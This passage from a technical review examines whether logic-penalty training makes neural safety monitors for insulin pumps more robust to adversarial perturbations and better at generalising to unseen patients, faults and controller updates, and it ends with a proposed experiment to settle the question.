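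The transferred test is more direct evidence about masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it a strong sign of masking when altered inputs made without access to a network fool it but those made with full access do not. The penalty-trained monitors did not show this pattern, because the transferred changes rarely altered their predictions. But those changes also had very little effect on the plain MLP, even though the direct FGSM changes lowered its F1, so they were too weak to show that the penalty-trained MLP is robust. They also affected the plain LSTM less than the direct changes did, with a flip rate below 0.23, about half the rate in the direct test.

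Even a full set of standard checks might not reveal gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes five common checks, although masking is the main source of its apparent robustness.

### Stronger tests of logic-trained networks

Iterative tests improve on FGSM by taking several smaller steps. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a single step may be ineffective on complex networks. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes AutoPGD, a stronger iterative test that adjusts its step size automatically.

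The logic-trained forecaster that An and colleagues used as a baseline for *LogiC-Diff* gained almost nothing under such tests. It learned from a penalty based on STL rules about traffic and air quality, but had no repair at run time. The table shows its mean squared error beside that of a plain forecaster and one with adversarial training:

| Disturbance | Plain | STL penalty | Adversarial training |
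|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Temporary sensor outage | 0.469 | 0.470 | 0.484 |
| False values added to readings | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.459 |
| AutoPGD, 100 steps and five restarts | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.226 |

The penalty lowered the error under AutoPGD by 0.008, less than the reported margin of error of about 0.011, and gave no benefit against the three sensor faults. Adversarial training lowered the AutoPGD error by almost a third but increased the error on clean data. An and colleagues conclude that logic regularisation alone provides little protection.

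This result makes a general protective effect of logic penalties less likely, but it does not directly contradict the pump results. The forecaster predicts numbers instead of raising alarms, and its penalty acts on the forecast instead of comparing an output with a fixed verdict. Testing whether the pump results hold would require running AutoPGD on the pump monitors.

An iterative test can also miss errors. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested logic-trained image classifiers with AutoPGD and then with a formal verifier. The verifier tries to prove that no change within the allowed range breaks the rule. These are some of the averages over five training runs:

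| Rule and logic | Passed AutoPGD | Formally verified | Verifier undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits keep their correct class, Gödel logic | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Digits keep their correct class, quantitative linear logic | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing stays distinct from footwear, DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing stays distinct from footwear, quantitative linear logic | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

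In the first row, the classifier passed the iterative test on nearly every image, but the verifier found a violation for nearly every image it checked. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradients of Gödel logic and DL2 vanish once an input satisfies the rule, so the search has no gradient to follow towards nearby violations. Their quantitative linear logic keeps a gradient there. A verifier could be practical for the pump's plain and penalty-trained MLPs, which have hidden layers of only 256 and 128 units, but proofs for an LSTM may be harder.

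The allowed changes should also be physically possible. *ROAST* (2026) considers glucose-management systems in which altered vital signs stay within plausible ranges and keep their normal relationships. FGSM can change a glucose reading and its trend in ways that no real set of readings would produce, so some of the flips in the pump experiment may be impossible in practice. Testing only consistent readings would give a better estimate of the risk.

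### Training for stability directly

Instead of penalising only recorded inputs, the 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues penalises the worst violation it finds near each one, as the 2024 comparison of differentiable logics did. In a test on handwritten digits, the rule was that a small change to the image must not change the output by more than 0.05:

| Training | Accuracy | Rule satisfied after random changes | Rule satisfied after worst-case changes |
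|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 penalty | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy-logic penalty | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

The plain network's results show that a noise test is a poor guide to performance under worst-case changes. Both penalties made the network much more stable, but accuracy fell by 2 points with DL2 and by 13 with fuzzy logic.

A pump monitor would face a similar trade-off. Suppose engineers require its output to match the result rule 10 gives for the true glucose level, even if the reading is wrong by up to 10 mg/dL. For a patient whose true glucose is 68, with insulin reduced but still running, the monitor must raise an alarm at every reading from 58 to 78. For a similar patient at 76, whom no rule flags, it must not raise one at any reading from 66 to 86. If the other inputs are the same, no monitor can meet both requirements for readings between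 66 and 78. Engineers would have to accept false alarms or missed hazards in that range, or use a more accurate sensor.

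## Patients, faults and systems absent from training

Noise and FGSM change a few numbers in otherwise familiar traces. In daily use, a pump's monitor must also handle patients who respond differently to insulin, faults that nobody injected during testing, and updated versions of the pump's controller. Safety rules should be most useful in these cases, because the network has no examples of them to learn from. As of October 2026, however, no published experiment appears to compare plain and penalty-trained monitors on patients, faults or systems left out of training, so the penalty's benefit there is supported only by reasoning and indirect evidence.

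### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Hazard analysis works back from accidents, so its rules cover dangerous situations that the training traces lack.
2. The rules give the right verdict in those situations.
3. The penalty brings the network's output into line with the rules on the training traces.
4. This agreement carries over to unfamiliar traces.

If all four are true, a penalty-trained monitor should make fewer errors on unfamiliar traces than a plain one.

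The claim about coverage has the most support. Zhou and colleagues point out that their hazard analysis does not depend on the type of attack. Insulin that keeps running at a glucose of 60 is dangerous whether the cause is a frozen variable, a programming error or an intruder. The rules refer to the controller's commands, not its code, so the group could use the same twelve rules for OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus. A different kind of system needs a new analysis, though, and *KnowSafe* limits its approach to systems in which a few state variables can define the safe and unsafe regions.

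The accuracy of the verdicts depends partly on the thresholds, which do not come from the hazard analysis. The penalty uses unfitted thresholds. With those thresholds, the same pump rules missed 30% of the hazards on Glucosym but only 4% on T1DS2013. The miss rate for an unfamiliar patient could be at either end of that range.

Zhou and colleagues do not report agreement on the training traces, though it is easy to measure as the average gap |p − r|. With a small penalty weight, agreement may hardly have improved.

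The claim that the network's agreement with the rules carries over to new cases is the weakest, because the loss covers only training inputs. For example, rule 8 for the pump flags an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is steady and above a threshold. Suppose that in the training data, insulin on board was below the threshold whenever the rule's other conditions were met, so the verdict was always 0. The network can match these verdicts without using insulin on board. If a new patient meets the same conditions with insulin on board well above the threshold, rule 8 gives a verdict of 1, but the network may still output a value near 0.

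Engineers can test without labels whether a penalty-trained network's agreement with the safety rules carries over to a new patient. They run it and a network trained without the penalty on the patient's recordings, then compare the average gap between each network's outputs and the rules' verdicts. If the two gaps are about the same, the agreement has not carried over.

But if all four premises are true, the rules give the right answer on unfamiliar traces, so engineers could run them as the monitor and leave out the network. The penalty is the better choice only if the rules are accurate enough to correct the network but still make enough mistakes for the network to improve on them.

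### Penalties on traces without labels

Checking a trace against the rules requires no label, so training can also apply the penalty to unlabelled traces from the new conditions, such as a new patient's first week of recordings, or to simulated traces. The network then learns to agree with the rules on these inputs, which removes most of the doubt about whether its agreement carries over to the new conditions.

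The unlabelled samples also strengthen the rules against the labels. Suppose a share u of the samples in a context has no label, and the same weight w applies to every sample. The idealised calculation for the penalty weight still holds, but with w replaced by:

w / (1 − u)

With nine unlabelled samples for every labelled one, u is 0.9, and a weight of 0.2 has the effect of a weight of 2, which is enough to make the monitor's decisions match the rules. If a context has no labelled samples, any positive weight pushes the output all the way to the rules' verdict. The network therefore reproduces the rules more slowly in wholly new situations, and can add something to them only in situations that resemble labelled ones.

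The disagreement penalty is also slow to correct confident errors on unlabelled samples. Suppose a rule flags an unlabelled sample for which the network outputs 0.01. If training uses only this sample and moves the network's score in small steps, the disagreement penalty needs about 19 times as many steps as the semantic loss, −ln p, to raise the output to 0.5. Engineers who want to use unlabelled traces would probably do better with the semantic loss, provided they trust the rules.

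No one appears to have applied the rule penalty to unlabelled samples when training a safety monitor, but experiments with images suggest that doing so can matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues obtained their large gain on handwritten digits by applying the penalty to 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Flinkow and colleagues also used few labels, but they left the unlabelled images out of training, and prediction accuracy fell in 21 of their 23 comparisons with the plain network. The two experiments used different rules, so the unlabelled images may not fully explain the difference in results.

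The digit experiment by Li and colleagues is a closer parallel to an unlabelled new patient. None of the 6s in the training set had labels, and a rule compensated for the missing labels. The experiment relied on having those images in the training set and on a rule that is almost always true.

Mezini and colleagues compared a local loss for temporal rules with a trace-level loss, which also covers cases that the network has completed itself. They tested each loss at ten weights on the Sepsis log, with 40% of the training activities replaced. With the local loss, between 97.8% and 98.8% of predictions obeyed the rules. With the trace-level loss, at least 99.3% did so at nine of the weights, but only 92.4% did when logic made up just 5% of the total loss. Penalising generated cases therefore improved compliance by about one percentage point, as long as the weight was large enough.

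### What the pump experiments left out of training

The group's own tests differ in how unfamiliar the test data were and in which monitors they covered:

| Test | What was new in the test data | Systems with reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulation runs | new runs from the same patients and fault catalogue | plain, penalty-trained and tuned-rule monitors |
| Unseen patients | 30% of the patients | tuned-rule monitor |
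| Clinical trial | other days from the same patients | penalty-trained and tuned-rule monitors |
| Attacks that avoid the alarm | the timing of the attack | KnowSafe with and without expert knowledge |

For the unseen-patient test, Zhou and colleagues fitted the rules' thresholds to faulty runs from 70% of the patients, chosen at random, and ran the rules on the other 30%. These are the results beside those for other ways of setting the thresholds. The early-warning column gives the share of correct detections that came before the hazard:

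| Source of the thresholds | False alarms | Missed hazards | F1 | Early warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own faulty runs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Other patients' faulty runs | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 92.2% |
| Fault-free runs | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 95.1% |
| No fitting (Glucosym) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 | not reported |

False alarms and missed hazards are both more common for unseen patients. A fitted threshold has to catch every hazardous training trace, so the patient who comes to harm at the lowest level of insulin on board sets it for everyone. Patients who tolerate more insulin then get false alarms, and a new patient who comes to harm at a still lower level gets no alarm. If seven patients set the threshold and an eighth comes from the same population, the chance that the eighth is missed in this way is one in eight for each such threshold.

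The test was probably small. Zhou and colleagues do not name the simulator, but one of the results they list for comparison exactly matches their Glucosym scores. If they used Glucosym, the test covered only three unseen patients. They do not mention repeating it with different patients, and the share of faults that caused hazards varied so much between patients that another three might give a quite different score.

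The comparison with fault-free runs matters in practice because nobody can safely inject faults into a real patient's pump. Training on faulty runs from other patients gave a miss rate of 8%, compared with 27% for fault-free runs, but also more false alarms. For real patients, Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the patient's physiological profile from measurements or physical exams and training the monitor on that profile. Engineers could then simulate faults on the profile, but the group has not tested how well such a monitor works on the real person.

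The last row of the table is the most relevant to the penalty, because both use the same unfitted thresholds. A network that perfectly reproduced the rules' outputs with these thresholds would have an F1 of about 0.81 on Glucosym. The plain MLP scored 0.89 on Glucosym patients it had trained on. Following the rules could therefore help on an unfamiliar patient if the plain network's score drops well below 0.81. Zhou and colleagues did not measure that drop.

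The clinical data come from a six-month trial of a commercial system, the t:slim X2 pump with Control-IQ, in 168 patients aged 14 to 71. For each patient, the group took 150 glucose readings and insulin records from each of 180 days, about 4.5 million samples in all, and labelled them with the same risk index. They trained on 80% of each patient's days and tested on the rest. The tuned-rule monitor had an F1 of 0.86 and the penalty-trained monitor 0.85.

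These scores are lower than most of the simulation results, although real life includes meals and exercise, which the simulations lacked, and the trial had no injected faults. The test shows that the method can produce a working monitor for another pump after fresh training, but not that a monitor trained on some patients works on others, or that one trained in simulation works on real people. It also gives no evidence that the penalty helped, because it has no score for a network trained without the penalty.

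Zhou and colleagues add that their monitors predicted 99.5% of the serious glucose events in the trial, defined as at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL or at least two hours above 300 mg/dL. These events are so extreme that a monitor that raised an alarm whenever glucose left the normal range would catch nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues give no false-alarm rate with the 99.5% figure, so it is weak evidence of the monitors' quality.

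In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues tested an unfamiliar pattern of attack, in which a simulated attacker who knows the system pauses whenever continuing would trigger the alarm. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation with the complete system, but left that range in 2,958 simulations (45%) with the version that lacked expert knowledge. Under the ordinary attacks, glucose left the range in 472 simulations with the complete system and 3,095 with the version that lacked expert knowledge.

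The result favours expert knowledge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The complete system also had safety limits in its path planner, as in the group's other comparison of these versions. The better predictor also faced a weaker attack, because an attacker has to pause more often when the alarm is more sensitive. The patients and the injected values were the same as before.

### Training data that differ from the test data

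The experiments of Mezini and colleagues include a mismatch of another kind. They sorted the cases by date, trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest, and they corrupted only the training data. The plain LSTM broke the rules far more often on the log with the most varied cases:

| Event log | Training cases | Different sequences among them | Rules | Plain predictions that obeyed, 10% of activities replaced |
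|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 547 | 438 | 39 | 85.0% |
| Closed IT problems | 590 | 61 | 7 | 99.8% |
| Travel permits | 1,665 | 50 | 56 | 99.6% |

A likely reason for the difference is that most Sepsis cases follow a unique sequence, so the network has to complete cases unlike any it has seen. The number of rules does not explain it, since the travel log has the most rules and very few violations. With either logic loss, nearly all the network's predictions for Sepsis cases obeyed the rules, which supports the claim that rule compliance carries over to new inputs, at least within the same process.

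But the predictions became no more similar to the recorded cases, even in a test that favoured the rules, which gives some reason to doubt the generalisation argument. A monitor might benefit more, because its single verdict is correct if it agrees with a correct rule, whereas a predicted sequence can obey every rule and still contain the wrong activities.

Mezini and colleagues suggest that rules could also help under concept drift, when a process changes over time. Their test cases came later than their training cases, but they did not measure whether the processes had changed, so the experiments do not show how much the loss helps under drift.

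Longer predictions are another possible test. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues say the dosing network's advantage grows on longer sequences because the rules do not depend on the data or the length. However, they are comparing performance on harder predictions, and they do not report training at one length and testing at another.

### When the controller is retrained

A monitor can also become less reliable when the monitored system changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor used a laser scanner (LiDAR) to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

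They saved the driving network at successive stages of training and let each version drive the same set of routes without the monitor. Then they replayed each recorded run with the monitor and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept an earlier false alarm from slowing the car and preventing the situation they wanted to study. They measured coverage, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented:

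coverage = crashes prevented / crashes that would occur without the monitor

Further training of the driving network sometimes lowered the monitor's coverage, although the monitor itself had not changed. Terrosi and colleagues also found that extra training can make the network's own driving safer but the car as a whole less safe. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose the monitor prevents 95% of crashes into large obstacles and 20% of crashes into small ones:

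| Stage of training | Impending crashes, large obstacles | Impending crashes, small obstacles | Coverage | Crashes that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| After | 10 | 30 | 39% | 24.5 |

The driving network now causes 40 dangerous situations instead of 100, but most of them are of the kind that the monitor handles badly.

Terrosi and colleagues call their study an initial exploration. They stopped training the driving network at an early stage, and their setup left out accidents that false alarms might cause. Their monitor was not a trained classifier with a penalty, but the same shift can affect any monitor because its error rates depend on the situations the controller creates.

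Controller updates also cause problems for a learned pump monitor, because its labels record what happened under the old controller. An update that makes the controller slower to reduce insulin raises the hazard rate but does not change the network's output.

The rules from a hazard analysis also depend on the controller, although less obviously. Each rule predicts that a hazard will follow within time T, and whether it does depends on the controller's later commands as well as its current one. Updating the controller therefore doesn't change which situations the rules flag, but it may change the share of flags that are correct.

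Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in *KnowSafe* that a change in configuration, patient physiology or environment requires recalibration or retraining. In simulation, engineers could rerun the same faults with the updated controller, label the new traces and train again. They would have to include the penalty each time, because training on labels alone gradually returns the outputs to the observed hazard rates. Flinkow and colleagues list as an open question whether a logical loss can help show that a property still holds after retraining.

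### A test that would decide the question

The existing simulators are sufficient for a direct test. Researchers would train both network types at penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with five random seeds each. The weight of 0 gives the plain monitor. Each training set then needs 50 training runs:

| Left out of training | Training data | Test data | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, T1DS2013 | the ten profiles used so far | twenty unused profiles | 50 |
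| Patients, Glucosym | nine profiles at a time | the tenth | 500 |
| Fault types | four of five types, on each pump simulator | the fifth | 500 |
| Controller and simulator | one pump system | the other | 100 |
| Driving situations | three of four situations | the fourth | 200 |

The total is 1,350 training runs of fairly small networks. The T1DS2013 simulator contains 30 virtual patients, and the group used only ten, so the other twenty could serve as a clean test set. Every comparison would include the tuned-rule monitor, with its thresholds fitted only to the training data.

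The five fault types in *KnowSafe* are freezing a value, adding to it, subtracting from it, and setting it to its maximum or minimum. Adding to the glucose reading and setting it to its maximum both make the controller give too much insulin, so if only one of them is left out of training, it is not really new to the monitor. A harder test would leave out every fault that leads to too much insulin. Leaving out a patient can also remove every hazard that a fault caused. In the journal paper, Zhou and colleagues mention a fault type that caused hazards in only one patient.

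The researchers should also compare monitors at equal false-alarm rates, so that a shift in the alarm threshold is not mistaken for better generalisation. They should report results for all five weights, because choosing the best one on the test patients would bias the comparison in favour of the penalty.

If the generalisation argument is right, the penalty should help more on unfamiliar traces than on familiar ones. Suppose it lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8% on new runs from the training patients. A drop from 30% to 20% on unseen patients would support the argument. A drop from 30% to 28% would mean that the penalty helps a little everywhere, but no more on unseen patients than on familiar ones.

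With twenty unseen patients, the researchers could average each patient's results across seeds and count how many patients did better with the penalty. If the penalty had no effect, 15 or more of the twenty would change in the same direction only about 4% of the time. The researchers could also train a version of the monitor with the penalty applied to unlabelled runs from the unseen patients, keeping separate runs for the final test.

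The comparison between the two pump systems would be the hardest to interpret because the controller, simulator and mix of hazards all change. Too little insulin led to a hazard in 3.4% of the Glucosym runs and 18.5% of the T1DS2013 runs. Training on Glucosym would therefore provide few examples of a hazard that is common in the T1DS2013 test data. Running both controllers on both simulators would separate the effect of a new controller from the effect of new patients.
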